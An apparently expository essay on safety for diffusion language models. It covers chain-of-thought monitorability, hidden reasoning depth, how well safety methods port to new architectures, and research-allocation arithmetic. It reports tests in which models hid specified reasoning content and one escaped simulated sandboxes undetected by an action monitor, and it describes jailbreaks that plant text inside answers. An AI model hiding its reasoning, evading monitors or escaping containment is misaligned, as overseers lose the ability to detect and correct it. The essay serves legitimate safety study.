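Engels and colleagues also warn that future models may be less transparent than DiffusionGemma. Its vectors between steps stay close to readable words partly because it builds them from token embeddings, which another design might not do. Heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result could make the intermediate states more opaque. Larger canvases would let a model finish a complex argument before any of it becomes fixed text. They therefore ask developers to repeat the depth and monitorability tests on each new architecture of this kind.

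### Weaker visible reasoning without a change of order

Visible reasoning can lose its value even if nobody adopts diffusion. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) draws on interviews with experts to describe how the foundations of AI oversight might erode. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its pre-release tests of new models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the same findings for a wider audience.

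AISI tested how much models can work out in their heads by giving them mathematics problems and not letting them write out their steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

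Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on a model's unseen computation, and AISI's test measures how much the model achieves within that limit. An autoregressive model can get better at reasoning without written steps even if its depth stays the same. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that this kind of reasoning improves with certain changes of architecture and with reductions in the base model's perplexity, which pretraining is meant to reduce.

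Another property is how well a model can control what its reasoning text shows. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to do this even when told that someone was monitoring them. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they do not measure how often models hide content in ordinary use. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control.

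A developer who can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning might monitor its actions instead, but AISI found that this can also fail. It told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complex actions.

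AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The same tests would be worth running on diffusion models, and Engels and colleagues recommend repeating the test of reasoning without written steps on DiffusionGemma. That test would need a new control, because Gemma 4 produces a one-word answer in a single pass, whereas DiffusionGemma can refine the same word up to 48 times. Researchers could measure how much unwritten reasoning the extra passes add by varying the number of passes while keeping the answer short.

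## How fast a change of generation method could come, and how fast safety methods have followed

Most language models still generated text from left to right in the second half of 2026. Engels and colleagues wrote in June that most frontier systems are autoregressive, and in August *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) described modern language models as autoregressive "by and large". Dieleman and the Engels team work at Google DeepMind, so they presumably know how at least one leading developer builds its models. No developer appears to have announced that its strongest public model uses diffusion, but companies disclose little about these models.

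Diffusion models have grown from a research idea into products. LLaDA appeared in February 2025, and a survey from that June, *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), calls it the first alternative of its kind to autoregressive large language models. In December, *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters at the Chinese company Ant Group. Inception Labs, which specialises in diffusion, introduced its commercial model Mercury 2 in February 2026.

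Google released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026, according to *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model* (Deutscher, 2026). Within weeks, other developers had built tools on it for speech recognition and for drafting radiology reports. Google's model card, *diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it*, showed about 1.95 million downloads in one month that summer.

### Speed and quality

DiffusionGemma generates about 1,500 tokens per second on a single H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. When a chip serves one user, it spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory. An autoregressive model loads them once for every token, whereas DiffusionGemma loads them once per pass and produces about 20 tokens each time. Each pass processes 256 positions but takes only about three times as long as a single-token pass of Gemma 4.

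This speed comes with some loss of quality. The table compares DiffusionGemma in its normal mode, the same weights generating text from left to right, the original Gemma 4, and Mercury 2. Gemma 4's speed includes the gain from multi-token prediction, which drafts a few tokens ahead and then checks them. Google estimated Mercury 2's speed from the public service, whose hardware is unknown.

| Test, score in % (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*) | DiffusionGemma | Same weights, left to right | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 |
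|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| Difficult reasoning (BigBench Extra Hard) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 48.9 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |

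DiffusionGemma scores 19.2 points below Gemma 4 in competition mathematics. The converted weights score 4.1 points below Gemma 4 when they run from left to right, and switching them to diffusion mode lowers the score by another 15.1. On the knowledge test, conversion causes most of the loss, 3.8 of 5 points. Part of the gap may come from shorter reasoning, because DiffusionGemma wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on average and Gemma 4 about 7,200.

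The gap may also be due more to this conversion than to diffusion in general. The developers mention a short fine-tuning phase, training that favoured speed over quality, and design choices inherited from an autoregressive model. Mercury 2 beats Gemma 4 on two of the five tests, but Inception Labs has not disclosed Mercury 2's size, so the two models may not be of similar size.

DiffusionGemma's speed advantage shrinks as the chip serves more people at once. At about 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction matches its total output and then overtakes it, because an autoregressive model can use each loading of the weights for many users. The developers had not yet optimised their software for large batches, so the crossover could move. For now, diffusion is most attractive to people who run a model on their own machine or need very fast answers, while a company that serves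 millions of users has less to gain from switching. That could change with newer chips, because computing power has been growing faster than memory bandwidth.

### The cost of converting a model

Google converted Gemma 4 with less than 10% of the tokens used to train the original. The first stage taught the model to restore noisy canvases. A moderate amount of this training was enough for direct answers, but coherent reasoning took longer. In the second stage, the model generated answers with many denoising steps, and Google rewarded good answers while training the model to reach them in fewer steps. This stage raised the average score on two benchmarks by 10 points and increased the output per pass from 5 tokens to nearly 20.

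Dream needed even less additional training in relative terms. Its developers added about 0.6 trillion tokens to the 18 trillion used to train Qwen2.5, or roughly 3%. Training from scratch takes far more. For example, Nie and colleagues used 12 trillion tokens for iLLaDA.

LLaDA's training gives a rough idea of what conversion and training from scratch cost. Nie and colleagues used 130,000 H800 hours to train it on 2.3 trillion tokens, about as much compute as an autoregressive model of that size would need. At the same rate, Dream's conversion would take about 34,000 hours and iLLaDA's pretraining about 680,000. The conversion would cost about $68,000 and the pretraining about $1.4 million, assuming a price of $2 an hour. A frontier model would cost far more to convert, but a company that could afford to train one could probably afford a few per cent extra.

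Training a diffusion model from scratch works, at least at this size. iLLaDA's base model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B and 51.1 for the first LLaDA. After instruction training, however, iLLaDA averaged 67.1 on seven benchmarks, compared with 77.1 for Qwen2.5. Nie and colleagues attribute much of this difference to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 had received. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so even the base model's result puts diffusion from scratch well behind current autoregressive models.

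Conversion is therefore the more likely route to a sudden change. Google released the Gemma 4 model in April 2026, two months before DiffusionGemma. A diffusion version can therefore follow an autoregressive release within about two months, although the work may have taken longer because the team may have had earlier access to the weights.

Outsiders may get little warning of a change in generation method. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* traces the model's block-by-block design to an unpublished manuscript that its developers wrote in June 2023, three years before the release. Google previewed Gemini Diffusion in May 2025. Willison, who had recorded it at 857 tokens per second, recalls in *DiffusionGemma* (2026) that Google announced nothing more about it until DiffusionGemma appeared 13 months later.

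### Partial changes

A provider can use more than one generation method. DiffusionGemma can generate text from left to right or by diffusion with the same weights, and its developers suggest choosing the mode for each request according to its difficulty and how quickly the user needs an answer. One product could then use both modes without users noticing. Its safeguards would have to work in both, since an attacker could look for requests that trigger the mode with weaker safeguards. A cautious provider could send risky requests to the left-to-right mode, where more defences have a track record, but it would first have to check that those defences still work on the converted weights.

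A system can also use diffusion in a way that hardly matters for safety. In speculative decoding, a fast drafter proposes several tokens and a slower model accepts or rejects them. Some recent systems use a diffusion model as the drafter and an autoregressive model as the checker. With the standard acceptance rule, the final text follows the checking model's probabilities, so refusal training in that model should keep its effect. Whether a product's safety methods need porting therefore depends on how it uses diffusion.

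### What happens to the old safety training

A converted model starts with the old model's weights, which carry the effects of its safety training. Google built DiffusionGemma from the final, fully post-trained version of Gemma 4. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), that post-training included measures to align the model with Google's safety policies. DiffusionGemma would have inherited their effects, but the conversion then changed the weights through two further stages of training. Its developers list helpfulness, mathematics, coding and following instructions as the goals of the second stage. Such training could weaken refusals even if nobody intended it.

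There is little evidence on which safety mechanisms survive conversion. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports that safety behaviour depends on small sets of "safety neurons" in both LLaDA and diffusion models converted from Qwen2.5. This is consistent with safety mechanisms surviving conversion but does not prove it, because LLaDA has such neurons and did not inherit them from another model. The method in *Don't Retrain, Align*, which keeps the new model's internal states close to the old model's, might preserve more, but testing this would require measuring refusals before and after conversion.

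DiffusionGemma's own documents do not settle the matter either. The benchmarks in its technical report test capabilities such as reasoning, coding and tool use, and none measures refusals of harmful requests. In the model card's safety section, Google states that DiffusionGemma went through the same safety evaluations as Google's Gemini models, without external filters, and produced "minimal policy violations". The evaluations covered child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment.

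The card gives no violation rates, so readers cannot compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4. It also does not describe any test of attacks that exploit diffusion, such as planting text in the middle of an answer. Its wording closely matches the safety section of the Gemma 4 report, and it refers to results "across all model sizes" although DiffusionGemma comes in only one size. Google may well have rerun every test on the new model and reused the text to describe similar results.

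### The return of continuous diffusion

The next diffusion models may differ from LLaDA as much as LLaDA differs from an autoregressive model. Continuous diffusion, for example, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and adds random noise to it instead of masking or replacing the token. The network learns to remove the noise gradually, and the system then turns the vectors back into words.

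Researchers tried continuous diffusion for language in 2022, but Dieleman recounts that virtually all new work after 2023 used discrete diffusion, in which the noise consists of masks or random tokens. This may be because Gulrajani and Hashimoto estimated in 2023 that a continuous model was 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one. By August 2026, researchers were returning to continuous diffusion. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a recent method, Embedded Language Flows, that works with vectors, converts them into tokens only at the end, and substantially outperforms discrete baselines. Other new methods generate text in one or a few steps.

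Several safety methods would then have to be adapted a second time. A2D trains LLaDA to predict an end-of-text symbol at masked positions, which a continuous model does not have. Defences that act on the earliest denoising steps would have no separate early steps to act on in a model that generates everything in one step. Monitoring could suffer more, because a model that keeps its text as unrestricted vectors until the end might lack the largely readable intermediate states that Engels and colleagues found in DiffusionGemma.

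Engels and colleagues consider it an open question whether frontier models will stop reasoning in readable text. Developers have a reason to move away from text, because passing only words from one step to the next discards a lot of information. But models learn to reason in natural language during pretraining, and changing that would probably take a lot of further optimisation.

### How long the first ports took

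The table shows how many months passed between LLaDA's release in February 2025 and the first published version of each safety method for a diffusion language model. For methods that appeared during 2025, it gives the longest possible delay.

| Method | First published for diffusion | Work | Delay after LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 2025 | Xie and colleagues; *A2D*; Yamabe and Sakuma | at most 10 months |
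| Activation steering | 2025 | Shnaidman and colleagues | at most 10 months |
| Unlearning | May 2026 | Lee and colleagues | 15 months |
| Monitoring of reasoning | June 2026 | Engels and colleagues | 16 months |
| Data filtering | none known by December 2026 | – | at least 22 months |

These delays seem to depend at least as much on attention and money as on how hard each method is to port. Adapting an older unlearning loss to LLaDA takes little effort, yet nobody published such an adaptation for 15 months. Lee and colleagues note that researchers had already studied jailbreaks and alignment for masked diffusion models by then, while unlearning remained largely unexplored. Filtering whole documents needs hardly any adaptation, but testing it means training a model from scratch, which few academic groups can afford.

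The figure for monitoring is an especially misleading measure of speed. Engels and colleagues published their audit at most 20 days after DiffusionGemma's release. Several of them, including Brendan O'Donoghue, had helped to develop the model, so they could presumably start before the public had access. Open weights helped others to move quickly too. Asaria and colleagues published a study of the order in which DiffusionGemma settles its tokens at about the same time. A first safety test can therefore take only weeks when researchers have access to a suitable model.

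The audit used monitoring tests adapted from a set that OpenAI had already published, and such tests will not always be available. The auditors' close connection to the developers also meant that Google was in effect examining its own model. Giving outside evaluators early access could make audits just as fast and more independent.

### From a first port to a reliable one

The first port of a method may not work well. In October 2026, five months after Masked Diffusion Unlearning appeared, Garber and Tirer published the two faults in it. Counted up to this correction, unlearning took 20 months instead of 15. Even 20 months may be too low, because their improved method still lacks a fine-tuning test.

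Work on refusals shows the same pattern. At least nine months after the first ports, *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) was still reworking how safety training should extend across denoising steps. In October 2026, *The Tokens Strike Back* tested the older DiffuGuard and a new defence that steers LLaDA and Dream during denoising. It ran two versions of DiffuGuard, one that may rewrite text an attacker has planted and one that may change only the positions that were masked at the start. The choice of version affects how to interpret the result, because a real service might have to leave the user's text alone.

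The paper describes the new defence's results as a trade-off that depends on the attack, not as general robustness against jailbreaks. One variant for Dream cut refusals of harmless prompts by 35.4 percentage points, but the share of harmful answers to a matching set of unsafe prompts rose from zero to 6.9%.

Adapting safety methods to a second change of architecture might go faster, because researchers now have ports to start from and some of the ideas, such as training a model to recover from any partial answer, are fairly general. But all the ports in the table are for models with open weights. Outside researchers cannot retrain, steer or apply unlearning to a closed model such as Mercury 2, so the delay for a closed frontier model would depend almost entirely on what its developer did before release.

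## How to divide safety research before a change

Preparing safety methods for a new way of generating text takes people and money away from protecting the models in use now. How much preparation makes sense depends on how likely the change is and how much of today's work would still apply afterward.

### What counts as a change

Google DeepMind's published safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan assumes that the current paradigm will remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future. It defines this paradigm by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently.

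This definition covers diffusion language models because it doesn't mention tokens or their order. Shah and colleagues' examples of alternatives are much further from the current paradigm, such as emulations of human minds and systems that hardly use learning. They write that if one of these replaced the current paradigm, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink their approach.

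They expect continuity partly because companies have invested heavily in hardware and skills for the present approach, so rival approaches start far behind. This obstacle hardly applies to diffusion, because Google converted Gemma 4 to a diffusion model with less than a tenth as many tokens as its original training used, and the result runs on ordinary AI chips.

A switch to diffusion could still weaken parts of the plan. Shah and colleagues leave goal drift to future research. This is the risk that a model reasoning at great length will revise its concepts and, with them, its goals. They consider it unlikely for now, partly because designers of current architectures gave up much of the capacity for sequential reasoning so that training could run in parallel. DiffusionGemma may be able to do up to 28.6 times as much unseen sequential computation as Gemma 4, so this reason may be weaker for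 diffusion models.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, defines the current paradigm more narrowly, as large transformers (the network design behind most language models) that developers pretrain on human text, fine-tune, and then run with fixed weights. It calls a change an evolution if a large community already works on it with frontier-scale models, and a paradigm shift if it brings something like a completely new architecture. Diffusion falls somewhere between the two. The diffusion model LLaDA is a transformer that learns by predicting text, but no developer has announced a diffusion model at the frontier.

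Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict, and recommend research on principles that would hold under any paradigm. Diffusion models are an easier case because researchers can already download them and test safety methods on them.

### How much present work would carry over

Tim Hua argued in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that alignment research on language models reduces the risk of catastrophe even if future AI is quite different. Researchers could repeat many evaluations and training experiments on a new kind of system, and well-aligned language models could help people build and oversee it. Research on chains of thought is the clearest exception, because it needs a system that reasons in visible text.

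Diffusion is a mild test of this argument, which also covers much stranger systems. The results so far mostly support it. Recovery training and the recipe for steering both worked on diffusion models after some changes. DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were also about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4's, although chain-of-thought monitoring was the expected exception.

But the argument is too optimistic in holding that tests using only a model's inputs and outputs transfer without modification. Such a test can run unchanged and still miss much of the risk. Wang and Asokan's prefix test ran on LLaDA, but it revealed less than half as many e-mail addresses as a test that also showed the model the text after them.

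Sceptics doubt that the problems themselves will stay the same, and compare safety research to work on transport problems in the 1890s. New York had more than 100,000 working horses, whose manure threatened public health. Planners could limit the number of horses or find better ways to remove the waste. Electric trams and cars later eliminated the problem but created new ones, such as exhaust fumes, that work on manure had not prepared planners to solve.

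Prefilling fits this comparison only partly. With diffusion models, attackers could still place harmful text in the model's answer, and could place it anywhere in the answer. Earlier work on prefills therefore remained relevant, but the old defences were no longer sufficient.

Another response to the sceptics is to look for principles that can outlast the technology. Noether's theorem of 1918, for example, connects each symmetry of physical laws with a conserved quantity. The original proof covered only classical physics, but the principle carried over to quantum mechanics. In safety research, one such principle may be that a model should learn to recover from partly harmful answers. The formula that Qi and colleagues used applies only to prefixes, but the idea also worked for LLaDA. Researchers could separate the idea from the formula with confidence only after testing another kind of model.

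Other researchers favour working on today's systems, because similar ones may become dangerous. They also point out that knowing what future systems will look like would improve their productivity only by a limited factor. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on some unknown detail, and the most likely possibility has probability $q$. If researchers put all their work into that possibility, the work is useful with probability $q$, so knowing the detail in advance would make them at most $1/q$ times as productive on average. If left-to-right generation has a 70% chance of remaining dominant, that factor is about 1.4.

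But this average can hide a very bad outcome. In the other 30% of cases, the researchers would have no suitable method when they needed one. That matters more for safety than for most research, because good results in one future cannot make up for a catastrophe in another.

*My research agenda and work* proposes a third option between studying current models and looking for fully general theory. It tries to predict the first AI capable of taking over in enough detail to foresee how its alignment might fail, and gives a 50% to 90% probability that this AI will be a language model with added abilities such as lasting memory and better planning. For generation order, the same approach would mean studying the designs that a leading developer is most likely to use, such as a converted model that generates text in blocks. Such predictions are difficult, and the paper reports that some forecasts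 from 2023 were largely wrong about how quickly these additions would become useful and in what order.

### Early and late work

Research that will eventually be needed can still be done too early. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 piece by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses how the value of work on distant risks depends on when people do it. Ord calls the main reason to wait "nearsightedness", meaning that people see a distant problem poorly, so early work may address the wrong risk or the wrong solution. Later researchers may also have better tools, or might have done the same work anyway.

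Some work is worth more the earlier it happens. This includes course setting (finding out which direction to take), efforts that bring in more researchers or money, and improvements in skills or organisation, which people then benefit from for longer. Serial depth, the number of stages that have to follow one another, is also a reason to start early, because extra staff cannot run the stages all at once.

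Ord thinks it plausible that specific research is less than a tenth as valuable now as it would be later, while work on growth or direction is ten times as valuable now. These are guesses, and he was thinking of risks mostly decades away. He also allows for some early technical research if it helps people choose a direction or attracts others to the field.

All of this applies to porting safety methods. A defence built around LLaDA's masks may turn out to target the wrong kind of diffusion model, which is a reason to wait. But unlearning shows why some work should start early. Garber and Tirer could find the faults in Masked Diffusion Unlearning only after Lee and colleagues had published it, and someone still has to test whether the improved method withstands fine-tuning. Ord is least certain about serial depth, and says examples from business suggest a lead time of a couple of years at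 most. The 20 months between LLaDA's release and the correction of Masked Diffusion Unlearning are within that limit.

Shah and colleagues reach a similar compromise. They want "anytime" safety methods, which a developer could deploy quickly if powerful AI arrived soon, so they concentrate on methods that fit current systems. They postpone work on risks that depend on abilities they don't expect soon, because mitigations are easier to design when people know how those abilities arise. Some evidence of this kind is already available for diffusion models.

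A major change may also come fairly soon. The 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* addresses people who think that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted $a$ years will probably last about $a$ more. A common formula for the chance that it ends within the next $t$ years is

$$P(t)=\frac{t}{a+t}.$$

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance would reach 25% after three years. For an advance as important as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance would reach 25% after a little over five years.

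These figures do not apply directly to generation order. A change to diffusion would be smaller than the invention of the transformer and might come sooner. But researchers were generating text from left to right long before 2017, and the rule gives the method a longer expected life if one counts from an earlier start.

The essay also predicts that companies will keep scaling language models for as long as that works. If progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying existing alternatives and then continue. Safety researchers who waited until then would have much less time than the 15 months it took to produce the first unlearning method for diffusion models.

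### A break-even calculation

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the chance of a change affects the choice between methods. Suppose an autoregressive-specific method is worth 10 units of safety now and 2 after a change, when only some of its ideas remain useful. An order-agnostic method is worth 6 now and 5.4 afterwards. It loses a little because it may still need new settings, such as new thresholds for a classifier.

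If $p$ is the probability of a change during the period in which the methods matter, their expected values are

$$V_{\text{specific}}=10(1-p)+2p=10-8p,$$

$$V_{\text{agnostic}}=6(1-p)+5.4p=6-0.6p.$$

The two are equal when $4=7.4p$, or when $p$ is about 54%. The order-agnostic method is a better choice than the autoregressive-specific one only when the probability is higher than that.

This result changes if researchers can adapt the autoregressive-specific method to work after a change. If the adapted method keeps 6 of its 10 units of value, its expected value becomes $10-4p$.

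| Chance of a change | Autoregressive-specific, no port | Order-agnostic | Autoregressive-specific, ported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 25% | 8 | 5.85 | 9 |
| 54% | 5.7 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.55 | 7 |
| 100% | 2 | 5.4 | 6 |

The ported method comes out ahead at any probability, even when the change is certain. In general, if the method is worth $k$ after a change, the break-even probability is

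$$p^*=\frac{4}{9.4-k},$$

which reaches 100% at $k=5.4$. How well a method can be ported may therefore matter more than whether it depends on generation order in the first place.

The choice also depends on the length of the period. By the Lindy formula with $a=9$, the chance of a change is 25% over three years and passes 54% only after more than ten. A developer choosing protection for next year's model would favour the autoregressive-specific method even without a port, while someone planning a ten-year research programme would be close to indifferent.

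### What porting costs and how long it takes

The calculation assumes that porting the method takes no work and is finished on the day of the change. If porting instead takes 15 months, as it did for unlearning, and the new kind of model stays in use for 36 months, the method is worth 2 for the first 15 months and 6 for the other 21, an average of about 4.3. Subtracting one unit for the work of porting lowers the method's value after a change to 3.3 and the break-even probability to 66%. The autoregressive-specific method is still the better choice in most cases, but no longer in all.

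Diminishing returns are another reason not to put everything into one kind of method. The first million dollars spent on a method usually achieve more than the tenth. Suppose that the value of each kind of research grows with the square root of the share $s$ of the budget spent on it. The best share for autoregressive-specific methods without a port is

$$s=\frac{V_{\text{specific}}^2}{V_{\text{specific}}^2+V_{\text{agnostic}}^2}.$$

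At a 20% chance of a change, the two values are 8.4 and 5.88, so about two thirds of the budget goes to autoregressive-specific methods and one third to order-agnostic ones. At 54%, the shares are equal. The break-even probability is therefore no longer a point where everyone should switch, and a moderate error in estimating it does little harm.

The model also treats the chance of a change as fixed, though developers can influence it. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* argues that if language models are unusually easy to align, making them more capable could reduce risk more than safety research does. The first superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would then be more likely to be a language model, rather than something harder to align. The argument uses a toy example with assumed probabilities, and faster progress would leave less time for all safety work.

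A milder version, in which a developer choosing between two designs that perform about equally well picks the one with more safety methods, is easier to defend. In the break-even model, lowering the chance of a change from 50% to 40% raises the expected value of an unported autoregressive-specific method from 6 to 6.8 without any new research.

### Methods that fail together

Adding up the value of each method ignores how the methods combine. Developers usually stack several safeguards so that an attack must get past all of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains why it matters whether the safeguards fail under the same conditions. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and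 nine of them add nothing.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden jumps in capability or models that only pretend to be aligned. Training on human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven. Training on AI feedback and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor are each vulnerable to six. The vulnerabilities of these three techniques overlap heavily because all three rely on the same basic training process. Representation engineering, which covers methods such as activation steering, is vulnerable to only two. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

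Generation order would fit with their seven conditions, although they don't include it. SafeDecoding and ordinary refusal training both act mainly on the first words of an answer, so a change to diffusion would weaken both at once, even if different attacks defeat them today.

In another invented example, a developer has three autoregressive-specific safeguards. Each lets through 10% of attacks now and would let through 80% after a change, and their failures are otherwise independent. Together they let through 0.1% of attacks now and would let through 51.2% after the change. If the developer replaces one of them with an order-agnostic safeguard that lets through 20% in both cases, the new combination lets through 0.2% now and would let through 12.8% after the change.

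If a change has probability $p$, the expected percentage of attacks that succeed is $0.1+51.1p$ with the original three safeguards and $0.2+12.6p$ with the mixed set. The mixed set is better if $p$ exceeds about 0.26%, so the replacement is worth having even if a change is very unlikely, although today it is only half as good as the safeguard it replaces.

Real safeguards do not fail independently, so the exact threshold means little. At the opposite extreme from independence, every attack that gets past the best safeguard also gets past the others. Both sets would then let through 10% of attacks now, but after a change the original set would let through 80% and the mixed set 20%. Under either assumption, a developer whose safeguards all depend on generation order gains from having at least one that doesn't. The break-even model leaves out this benefit because it values each method as if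 it worked alone.

### Order-agnostic methods

These calculations support putting some money into methods that don't depend on generation order, such as filtering training data and checking finished answers. These methods also protect current models, so little of the work would be wasted if the change never came.

However, an order-agnostic method can still stop working, because the definition only guarantees that developers can apply the method to a diffusion model. For example, the plain safety reminder that Li and colleagues tested was almost useless against DIJA. The value of 5.4 in the break-even model would be far too high for such a method.

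Extra money may also change little where companies already have good reasons to pay. Anthropic developed its classifiers to protect Claude, and that reason remains even if generation order changes. Outside funders could do more by paying for tests that nobody has run, such as a comparison of autoregressive and diffusion models trained on the same filtered corpus.

### Early ports

Porting a method before a change shortens the period afterward when the method hardly works. In the break-even model, suppose that a port subtracts one unit of value whenever it happens. Porting early gives an expected value of $9-4p$, where $p$ is the chance of a change, because the developer loses that unit even if no change comes. Waiting gives about $10-6.7p$, because the developer loses the unit only after a change but then has 15 months of weak protection. Porting early is better if $p$ exceeds about 38%.

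That assumes the port fits the model that eventually arrives, which is doubtful. *Beyond Token Positions* considers only masked diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream, and most of the other ports in the literature also target these models. A port made for masked diffusion models might not fit DiffusionGemma or a continuous diffusion model. If an early port has only a 50% chance of fitting, and is worthless if it doesn't fit, then waiting is better than porting early no matter how likely a change is.

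This is a good reason not to port everything, but a weaker reason to avoid trials that take little work, such as training with MOSA or computing a steering direction. These trials are partly what Ord calls course setting, because they show which part of a method depends on order. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve for when conditions change, and a tested port could serve that purpose. It makes sense to favour DiffusionGemma for such ports, because its block design comes from a leading developer and differs from the designs researchers have studied most.

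### Evaluations that do not assume prefixes

Better tests help whether or not models keep generating text left to right, because they can also reveal weaknesses in autoregressive models. For example, recovery training protected Llama 2 less against harmful text later in the answer than at the start, and prefix tests alone would not have shown how large the difference was.

*TrustLDM* (2026), a benchmark for diffusion models, varies both the decoding order and the text placed around the answer. In one setting, no answers were harmful under any of six orders without added text. With text both before and after the answer, the average rate of harmful answers ranged from 33% to 90% across the settings reported for one set of requests. In one of these settings, the rate also varied widely with the order. It was 0% from right to left, 12% from left to right, and 54% when the model first filled the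 positions where its top prediction had the largest lead over the next one.

A developer might reply that its users cannot create the danger these tests measure. A company that runs its own model can fix the decoding order and prevent users from writing in the answer field. For that company, a 90% failure rate with planted text is a poor measure of the risk to its service, and money spent on lowering that rate might do more good elsewhere.

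This objection is convincing for some closed services, but not for open-weight models, where the user controls both settings. It also doesn't apply to tests for unlearning or data filtering, which are meant to reveal what the weights contain. A sensible evaluation would therefore report results for the settings users can reach and, separately, for the full range available to someone who has the weights.

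### Safety audits before release

Audits before release can detect problems that general research on diffusion would miss, because they examine the model that people will use. Engels and colleagues published their transparency audit within weeks of DiffusionGemma's release, which shows how quickly such work can be done. A fuller audit would also compare refusals before and after conversion and test attacks that plant text inside the answer.

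The timing of safety work matters most for models with open weights. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google describes working with internal safety teams before release and commits to monitoring how people use the models afterwards. Monitoring can reveal misuse, but Google cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Shah and colleagues recommend having separate teams build a model's safeguards and test them by attacking them, so that the testers do not share the builders' blind spots. They also recommend giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because real attackers may put in more effort.

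But an audit is only as reliable as its measurements. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks, found that estimates of harmful compliance depended strongly on the judge when answers were borderline. Benchmark design also had a large effect on how often models seemed to refuse harmless requests. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by choosing a lenient judge or a convenient test. The audit recommends using several kinds of evaluator and measuring harmful compliance and needless refusal together, so that a model cannot look safe merely by refusing too much.

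Comparing a converted model with its original corrects for a lenient judge only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both models' text. That is doubtful, given how far two judges disagreed about Dream's answers to DIJA. Auditors should therefore check the judge against human labels for each model before comparing the two.
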